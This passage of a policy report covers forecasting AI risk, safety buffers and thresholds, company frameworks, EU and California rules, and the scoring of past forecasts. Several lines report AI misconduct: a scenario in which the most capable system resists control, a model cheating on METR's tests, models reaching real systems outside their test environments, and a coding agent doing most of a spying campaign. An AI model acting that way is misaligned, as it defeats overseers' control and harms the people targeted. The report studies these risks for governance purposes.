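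A further 170 experts rated a selection of the risks that the models had proposed, and 120 rated those that people had proposed, without knowing the source. The experts judged 93% of the models' risks to be systemic, while seven senior specialists accepted about 75%. The share was below half in most groups for the risks that people had proposed. But raters thought these were more likely and more severe, though less original.

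The comparison favours the models somewhat. They were told to give systemic consequences, under a definition adapted from EU rules, and the raters used a similar definition, so a risk could score well if it was described in grand enough terms. One griefbot risk was that lawsuits over avatars would overload courts worldwide. The specialists rejected some ideas because they were too vague or applied to any AI product.

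They also added 19 risks. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would ever hear of it. Another was the electronic waste from discarded toys. The models had proposed no environmental risks, and Fröhling and colleagues warn that language models mostly recombine what people have already anticipated. They suggest using models to produce a broad list and people to judge it and add context. That seems sensible, but all four products offer personal support, so the study did not test whether models can predict what happens when agents make payments or run projects.

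### Persuasive stories and missing futures

Each detail added to a scenario can only make the whole story less probable, but people often think a detailed story is likely because it is easier to imagine than a bare claim. If a scenario has six independent features, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all six is 1 in 64. Links between the features raise that figure, but a full narrative contains dozens of claims. GO-Science says repeatedly that its scenarios are not predictions. It also asks readers to suspend disbelief, which helps them take part in the exercise but may leave them with too strong an impression of one future.

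The choice of axes also determines which futures the scenarios cover. The ICO's *Annex I* lists controllability and reliability among many possible variables, but the final grid combines them with other abilities into a single "capability" axis. The ICO then assumes that highly capable agents are also easier to control, so its grid has no place for a future like Take-Off, in which the most capable system resists control. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI gets more use. It acknowledges that few people might adopt powerful agents, but none of its five scenarios covers this case, while one of the ICO's four does. Officials who used both sets would therefore consider futures that they would miss by using only one.

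Adapting scenarios to one policy area can further narrow the range of futures considered. Britain's health department used only the three GO-Science scenarios with advanced AI, because it assumed AI would be highly capable. It then asked clinicians, regulators and others whether its versions were credible. The exercise was more relevant to the department, but it did not test which plans would fail if AI progress stalled.

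The most serious practical difficulty is setting priorities without probabilities. GO-Science declines to estimate how likely its five scenarios are, and argues that neither more data nor more calculation can resolve this kind of uncertainty. It also says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so their probabilities could not add up to 100%. It advises looking for actions that help in more than one scenario. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* supports part of this position, arguing that human extinction is too unlike any past event for anyone to estimate its odds from experience.

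This reply works well for cheap measures that help in almost every scenario, such as teaching people to use AI safely, but less well for an expensive measure that helps in only one. GO-Science also makes some judgements of likelihood itself. In its key findings, it expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is one of the less likely scenarios.

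To choose between two measures, ministers can work out how likely a scenario must be for both to have the same expected saving. Suppose two programmes cost the same. A retraining fund would save £10 billion if AI displaced workers on a large scale and nothing otherwise, while better cyber defences would save £4 billion either way. The fund has the higher expected saving only if the probability of mass displacement is above 40%. If ministers are confident that the probability is below that, they can choose the cyber defences without knowing whether it is 5% or 25%.

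*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving two numbers when the evidence is thin. If a die has one side that shows stars, two that definitely don't, and three that nobody has seen, the "belief" that it will land on stars is 1/6, the share that the evidence supports. The "plausibility" is 4/6, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out. The gap between them measures ignorance. If mass displacement had a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 30%, ministers should choose the cyber defences. If the plausibility were 60%, the evidence would not be enough to decide, and ministers would have to judge how much they were willing to pay for protection against something that may never happen.

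## Turning forecasts into thresholds, safety buffers and rules

A forecast changes what a company does only if someone has decided in advance which result will lead to which action. Companies and governments do this by setting thresholds that trigger protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, tighter security around the model's weights or a delayed release. Tests are imperfect and models keep improving, so a careful developer leaves a safety buffer by starting protections below the level it thinks is dangerous.

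### Working out when protection must start

In an invented example, a developer's experts judge that an agent with a time horizon of 40 hours could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The developer's best model has a horizon of 10 hours. Outsiders could multiply that by 1.5 with better tools and scaffolds, so the developer should plan as though the model were already at 15 hours. If the horizon of its best model doubles every d months, then:

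time left = d × log₂(danger line / (measured horizon × outsiders' factor))

With METR's doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, the time left is 4.3 × log₂(40/15), or about 6 months. With the longer-run doubling time of 7 months, it is about 10 months. At the faster rate, a developer that ignored the outsiders would think it had 8.6 months.

An error in the starting point can take away even more time. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the developer loses one doubling time, which leaves 1.8 months at the faster rate and 2.9 at the slower. An error of that size is realistic, since the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than twice its central estimate. The developer loses the same amount of time if outsiders can multiply the horizon by 3 instead of 1.5.

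The developer also learns little between tests and needs time to build the protection. It therefore has to act on any test result that could grow into a dangerous one before the next test and the building work are over:

trigger level = danger line / (outsiders' factor × 2^((test interval + building time)/d))

If the protection takes two months to build, the trigger levels are as follows.

| | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
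|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 4.3 months | 11.9 hours | 7.3 hours |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 16.3 hours | 12.1 hours |

At the faster rate, a developer whose model has a 10-hour horizon can wait for the next test if it runs tests every three months, but has to start building now if it runs them every six. If the tests might understate the horizon by half, all four trigger levels halve, and the developer has to start now in every case.

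The 40-hour horizon is the least certain number, because no agent becomes dangerous at an exact horizon, and a horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to ability in biology or fraud. Companies therefore describe most of their thresholds in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. They then have to decide which test results would show that a model is close to a threshold, and that choice carries part of the forecast's uncertainty.

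### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation and set times for testing among the elements company policies share, though the details differ a good deal. The table compares three companies, using the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company has since revised.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
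|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation and tools | No fixed method; the company reports its tests and results | Best available scaffolds, highest settings and few refusals; fine-tuning if the company will release the weights | Scaffolds and other augmentations that people are likely to use |
| Later enhancements | Periodic reports reassess the risk | One test gives only a lower bound; staff watch for new techniques | Tests try to cover systems that others will probably build |
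| Re-testing | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model | Much more capable agents, and major changes such as access to fine-tuning | Regular, and more frequent if progress speeds up |
| Buffer | No set size | "Appropriate safety margins", with no set size | An alert level that warns of a crossing before the next test, with no set size |

Earlier versions of these policies were more exact. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before the next level. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in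 effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer had to cover effective compute that could grow fourfold between tests, which left only a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey would have used up that margin on the tasks they helped with.

The buffer was also hard to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step. That month, the company dropped the figure and doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months. It explained that testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of well, and that the science was not yet good enough to set a precise buffer.

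Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) replaced the number with a procedure. Staff had to test versions of the model without safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next full assessment, and allow for the possibility that someone would steal the model or that customers would fine-tune it. If they could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that estimating future enhancements was very difficult.

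Much of this procedure is absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that one developer's pause could let the least careful developers set the pace of development. The new version does improve on the old one in an important way for augmented systems, because one threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross that threshold by widening an agent's permissions without changing the model.

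Anthropic has also struggled to define its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold a year, because two years of progress fit into one. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, which used a similar but not identical measure, was about a doubling, but its interval was too wide to settle whether the company has reached the threshold.

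### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and biology explicitly refer to a model with tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adds that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This creates a safety buffer with no specified size, and how large it is depends on how good the tests are.

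OpenAI applied the rule to a model called Astra. On 7 August, the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) had confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

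The release came 27 days after the first notice, which suggests a developer can build some protections quickly. But OpenAI had already been tightening its research environments after a security incident, and a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold in mid-August. The company had also written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first notice, still described that revision as future work. A forecast with a date might have prompted the work earlier.

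In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This earlier check suits agents better than one before release, because a model in training may already have tools and an internet connection.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards do not state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The required confidence also affects how wide a safety buffer must be. A developer that must be 99% sure a model is below the danger line needs a much wider buffer than one that must be 60% sure. None of the three companies publishes a required confidence level for this in these policies.

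### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security describes the forecaster's work in more detail than any of the company policies.

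Companies that sign the chapter agree to do the following:

1. Define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions.
2. Elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, for example by adjusting its scaffold, tools and computing budget, or by fine-tuning it.
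3. Match the expected conditions of use. This includes the systems they plan to build the model into, and those that people already build around similar models, if the company knows of them and can't exclude a similar use.
4. Add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, for under-elicitation and for safeguards that fail.
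5. Run lighter tests at set trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute or a change in the model's tools.
6. Update their report to the EU's AI Office when something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, such as new tools or a new kind of integration.

Under the third commitment, a developer couldn't test a model only as a chatbot when it knows that thousands of published tools let agents make payments. But the commitment covers only systems that people already build or plan to build. The safety margin has to cover whatever they invent later, and the Code gives no size or formula for that margin, so two companies could both follow the Code and choose margins that differ by a factor of ten. The required dates are more useful if companies publish them, because outsiders can later compare them with what happened.

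Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore challenge a margin that looks too small, though without an agreed method it would have to argue each case on the evidence.

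### California's law and the international report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess models against them and apply safeguards. Lawmakers did not set the thresholds or a buffer themselves. Anthropic endorsed the law and approves of the flexibility this gives developers. Developers face penalties mainly for failing to publish the required documents, misdescribing the risks or breaking their own framework, so a vague framework is easier to obey than an exact one.

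The law sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's 2025 framework did. It covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, while the framework covered thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that applied its old safety buffer to the new definition could find that models it had considered safe were already too close to the threshold.

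Developers must also publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a covered model, and explain how they decide what counts as substantial. A new browser tool might change what a model can do far more than another week of training, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether adding the tool is a substantial modification.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Thresholds are one response, because a government can agree on a rule now and apply it only if the evidence arrives. This works only if tests detect in time that a system has crossed the threshold.

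### Why rules about training miss cheap enhancements

The EU and California laws both use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before training begins, and that figure is harder to dispute than a test score. The thresholds also exempt most small companies from the rules.

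But training compute reflects little of what people add to a model afterwards. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU's threshold, and another firm uses 1% more compute to teach it to use tools. If this enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model now performs some tasks like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, four times the threshold, but the official total has risen only to 8.08 × 10²⁴. A better scaffold would not raise the total at all.

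The firm that made the change probably has no new duties as a model provider either. The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold protects thousands of small firms from rules meant for a few large ones, but nearly every enhancement discussed here falls below it.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, partly on the basis of the tools it can access. This is a sensible correction, but the Commission first has to notice the model. In a proposal for American law, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering models that are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to catch very large developers. Regulators would then depend more on good elicitation, since an under-tested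 model could escape the rules altogether. A reasonable compromise is to use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the results of testing with tools to decide what protection those models need.

### Who answers for a tool added after release

Suppose the village hall's software supplier connects the tariff agent to the hall's bank account. The treasurer gets tired of approving payments and turns off the approval step. The agent then pays a fraudulent invoice. The developer built a model that treated the invoice as genuine, the supplier gave it the means to pay, and the treasurer removed the approval step that could have stopped the payment.

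Only the developer can retrain the model. It can also afford expensive tests and, if it hosts the model itself, see patterns of misuse across many customers. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how models that needed stronger protection would meet its standards even in a partner's environment. But a developer can't know about every bank account that users connect to the model, and it would probably forbid many useful tools if it had to pay for every mistake.

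The supplier knows which tools and permissions it has added. It could cap payments at £200 or delay payments to new payees by a day, at little cost. Under the AI Act, a firm that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, though those rules apply later than those for general-purpose models. But a supplier can't be expected to test whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

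Blaming the treasurer might settle who pays but would prevent few losses, since most people in Anthropic's trial of human approval let the dangerous command through. The case for blaming the treasurer is that they agreed to the risk in some sense and know best what a normal invoice looks like.

It makes sense to give each duty to whoever can most easily prevent the failure. The developer would be responsible for what a competent outsider could do with widely available tools, the supplier for the permissions it grants, and the treasurer for keeping to conditions that the supplier has clearly explained. Suppliers would then be mainly responsible for the audits that Sharkey and colleagues propose for every expansion of a system's affordances. Developers could help by publishing the limits of their own tests, so that a supplier would know, for example, that nobody had tested the model with a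 payment tool. OpenAI already documents foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

Dividing duties between supplier and user doesn't work for deliberate misuse. A criminal who builds a fraud agent is both supplier and user, and will ignore both sets of duties. The model's developer then has to prevent the harm by controlling access to the model or by leaving a wide enough safety buffer before release.

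### How wide the buffer should be

Wide buffers can bring in restrictions and other burdensome precautions long before they are needed. Suppose the developer in the first example assumes the faster doubling time, tests every three months and allows for a measurement error of a factor of two. It starts building protection at about 6 hours. If the slower rate is right and the tests were accurate, the model line becomes dangerous 15 months later, and customers face about 13 months of restrictions before they are needed. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and its precautions in August also included a two-week pause in some training.

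Repeated false alarms would also weaken the rule. Managers who have been through several unnecessary delays will want to move the threshold, and rivals may take customers during those delays. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this pressure. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparable model without them, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval from its board and an independent trust if a decision to proceed rests largely on what competitors are doing.

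Weak forecasts leave developers less certain where the danger line lies, which normally calls for a larger buffer. They are also a good reason not to put a sixfold margin into law, since nobody can show that six is better than three or ten. The developer can reduce the buffer it needs by testing more often, which in the example raised the trigger level from 7.3 to 11.9 hours, or by preparing protections in advance so that it can switch them on quickly.

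The threshold for acting also depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose protection costs £10 million a month, and a model past the danger line would cause an expected £40 million of harm a month without it. Protection is then worth buying once the chance that the model has crossed the line exceeds 25%. A developer that waited until the chance passed 50% would act too late. With Astra, OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, and better evidence confirmed the danger 25 days later. We can't tell from one case how often such caution would be unnecessary.

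The argument for a wide buffer is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies if a later test goes badly. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that such a model might never pass the policy's tests of safeguards against misuse.

If a model's weights are public, its buffer has to last for years instead of until the next test. Suppose outsiders can at first multiply the 10-hour model's horizon by 1.5, and this factor doubles every year as scaffolds and fine-tuning improve. The model reaches 40 hours after about 17 months without any further work by its developer. To stay below 40 hours for three years, it would have to start at no more than 3.3 hours. The yearly doubling is invented, and Eli and Joel found too little data to estimate the real rate. Defences may also improve over those three years, and other models may pass 40 hours anyway,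 which would reduce the extra harm from this one. An unsure developer can host the model for a year and see what people build around it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

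## Checking forecasts against what happened

Once the date in a forecast has passed, anyone can score it. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters most often use the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that the village hall will overpay for electricity by more than £100, and another gives 60%. If the hall overpays by that much, the first scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the second scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster should at least do better than that. Squaring the error also rewards honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating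 the probability they believe.

One overpayment doesn't show that 60% was the better forecast, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. A fairer test is calibration, which means that events happen about as often as forecast. For example, events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. Testing this takes many events. If a forecaster correctly gives 20% to each of 20 unrelated events, four should happen on average, but anything from one to seven would be unremarkable. If the true chance were 30%, the average would be six, so even 20 events can't reliably distinguish a 20% chance from a 30% chance.

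A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If two of ten halls overpay, a forecaster who gave every hall a 20% chance of overpaying was perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who gave those two halls 60% and the rest 10% has a better score, 0.04, and has also told the committees which halls need help.

### The 2025 survey

The best public test of AI forecasts so far began in late 2024, when the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers from 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Its combined forecast is the median of the individual forecasts.

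| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Combined forecast | Result | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Faster |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About the same |
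| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About the same |

The forecasters did well overall, and their largest error was on Cybench, the test most relevant to cyberattacks. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave and suggests two causes. Some forecasters judged the test to be hard without projecting the past trend in scores forward. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish rather than what their systems could do. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) also acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they gave participants an outdated starting figure, a best score of 35%, when an American government institute had already measured 45%.

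An outdated starting figure also affected the forecast of AI companies' revenue. The combined forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Participants had started from $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. With the correct figure and the same expected growth, the forecast would have been about $22 billion. The starting figure therefore explains less than half of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

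Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. The average across all seven questions with ranges was roughly three quarters, close to the 80% target. But this is weak evidence of calibration, because the 130 ranges for Cybench all concern one event, and whatever misled one forecaster probably misled others.

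The survey also covered risk. Participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of what its models could do, and the combined forecast on three of these questions can be scored:

| Rating | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity reaches "medium" | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy reaches "medium" | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk reaches "high" | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

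The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Without the last question it would be 0.14, which is respectable. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question ambiguous, because OpenAI had rewritten its categories, but the organisers later settled it as a "yes". That ruling determined whether the forecasters looked good or bad. The "yes" also doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon with OpenAI's models, because it records how the company classified them, and the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

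AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that helped run the survey, notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030. But people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the results can't show whose timeline is right.

### The 2026 survey and other forecasts for this year

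AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, but there are no final results yet because the questions depend on data up to the end of December. One question asks how fast METR's time horizon will double. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, a prediction market that copies the question, gives the rule for settling it, which is to fit a line through the record-setting models of the previous 12 months. A trader there calculated that the answer would have been 3.7 months if METR had stopped measuring after Claude Opus 4.6.

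METR kept taking measurements, but they became much harder to interpret. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon using three ways of treating the model's cheating, and the results ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Whoever resolves the forecasting question will have to choose among figures like these, and that choice could affect participants' scores more than their skill does.

Another panel's forecast was nearly reached before its survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May and asked for the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecast implies a doubling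 time of about seven months, which matches the long-run rate. The faster rate that METR has measured since 2023 would have given nearly 6 hours.

### Cotra's predictions

In January 2026, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of a horizon under 15 hours. This was one of a larger set of predictions, which Cotra made after scoring a similar set for 2025. In the 2025 set, Cotra had expected too much progress on most benchmarks and too little revenue. Cotra abandoned the 24-hour forecast by early March. The blog's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 had already come within one doubling of 24 hours, with ten months left.

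The results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a simple correction would not work. A forecaster who lowered every estimate after 2025 because benchmark progress had been slower than expected would have done even worse in 2026.

Cotra also chose ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the first five by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. If these probabilities were right, AI should complete four of the first group and one of the second, for an average Brier score of 0.16. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed the forecasts early, in August. By then AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both in the easier group, but had not organised a 100-guest wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

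Several tasks were hard to judge. Cotra had given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but some readers doubted that an agent could explain its result well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but the wording didn't make that clear. Two AI models that helped with the scoring gave different answers on whether an agent could already plan a child's birthday party.

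The January forecasts also included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. Cotra did not automatically raise these estimates in August. Tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI systems, so fast progress on them is weaker evidence about the automation of research or loss of control.

### Warnings about harm

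Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published dated forecasts about AI and cyberattacks since 2024. In these forecasts, "highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90%, and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of attack. It judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, because advanced attacks would still need skilled people.

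Six months later Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. People still took part, so the campaign is consistent with the NCSC's forecast, but only barely. Scoring a forecast of a fully automated attack will first require deciding how much human involvement such an attack can include. A forecast of 30% will then score 0.49 if one occurs in time and 0.09 if none does.

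The forecast of more attacks by existing methods has matched events well. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This pattern may not last. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title describes a much larger change in what AI can do.

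The timing surprised people more than the type of attack. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought attackers were likely to use AI against known weaknesses in old technology at scale by 2028. The marked rise in such attacks came years earlier. A forecast that something will happen "by 2028" counts as correct if it happens in 2026, even if the forecaster thought 2028 far more likely. Separate probabilities for 2026, 2027 and 2028 would have shown the error in timing.

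Some of the year's incidents involved no attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) briefly describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their security tests over the summer. These events were far less serious than the unrecoverable loss of control to which Cotra gave a 0.5% chance. But a risk model that starts from the number of attackers, as SaferAI's does, cannot account for them.

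### Why harm is harder to score

Forecasts of attacks are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, because victims often hide attacks or never notice them, while scores appear on a known date and anyone can look them up. Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 cases of invoice fraud, but 150 occur and people report 40% of them. The record shows 60 cases, so the forecast looks too high when it was too low. If people report 60% the next year, recorded cases rise by half, to 90, even though the actual number hasn't changed. The summer's test incidents are public because companies disclosed them, and nobody outside those companies can say how many others there were.

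Evidence also arrives late. On 3 November, officials said that exploitation of software flaws had not yet risen in line with the surge in newly discovered ones (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had begun rising in September. The two statements are about slightly different things, but a forecaster who had scored the year's warnings in October would have marked them down too early.

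Even a reliable count of attacks leaves the cause of any increase uncertain. In 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* named more attacks, with greater complexity and impact, as the evidence that would show attackers were using AI effectively. Naming this evidence in advance was good practice, but attacks can also increase because a criminal group recruits more people or because more businesses go online. It would be better to compare attacks that show signs of AI use with similar ones that don't, although investigators can't always tell them apart.

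A warning may look mistaken because it led people to prevent the harm. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then fixed flaws at record rates. If attacks had stayed rare, it would have been unclear whether the warning was wrong or the repairs had worked. The NCSC partly dealt with this problem in 2025 by making one forecast conditional. It said critical systems might become more vulnerable if defences lagged or didn't change, so the forecast isn't scored if defences keep up.

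Scoring barely works for forecasts of rare catastrophes. The date biology experts gave for AI to match virologists on a test was years too late, and this was clear within months. Their estimate of a 0.3% annual chance of a deliberate or accidental epidemic is much harder to check, because a decade without one is only about 13% more probable if the annual chance is 0.3% than if it is 1.5%. Forecasters can learn more by scoring the earlier steps in a risk pathway, such as how many fake invoices get past a bank, because those happen often enough to count.

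### Keeping a record

Carlini (2025) ran a forecasting exercise of thirty questions about AI and advises readers to write down their answers before seeing anyone else's, so that they have a record of what they believed. For a risk forecast, making and later using such a record could take six steps.

1. Write the question, the full specification of the system, the probability or range, and a date. State which data will settle the question and who decides if they are ambiguous. Where timing matters, give probabilities for several dates.
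2. Record the starting figure and when somebody measured it. Check for a newer one on the day the forecast is made.
3. For a harm, state what share of incidents people are likely to report. Give one probability for present defences and another for the improvements that a warning might prompt.
4. Revise on fixed dates, such as every three months, and whenever a result falls outside the stated range, an assumption fails or the system gains new tools or permissions. Keep the old version and add the reason for the change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good example: two forecasters shortened their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, and listed the new data that had persuaded them.
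5. Score every version, including those that later turned out to be embarrassing, and group the results by probability to check calibration.
6. Leave the method alone after one miss within the stated range. Change it when separate questions miss in the same direction, when 80% ranges contain far fewer than 80% of the answers, or when something happens that was on nobody's list. In the last case, search again for missing pathways before adjusting any numbers.
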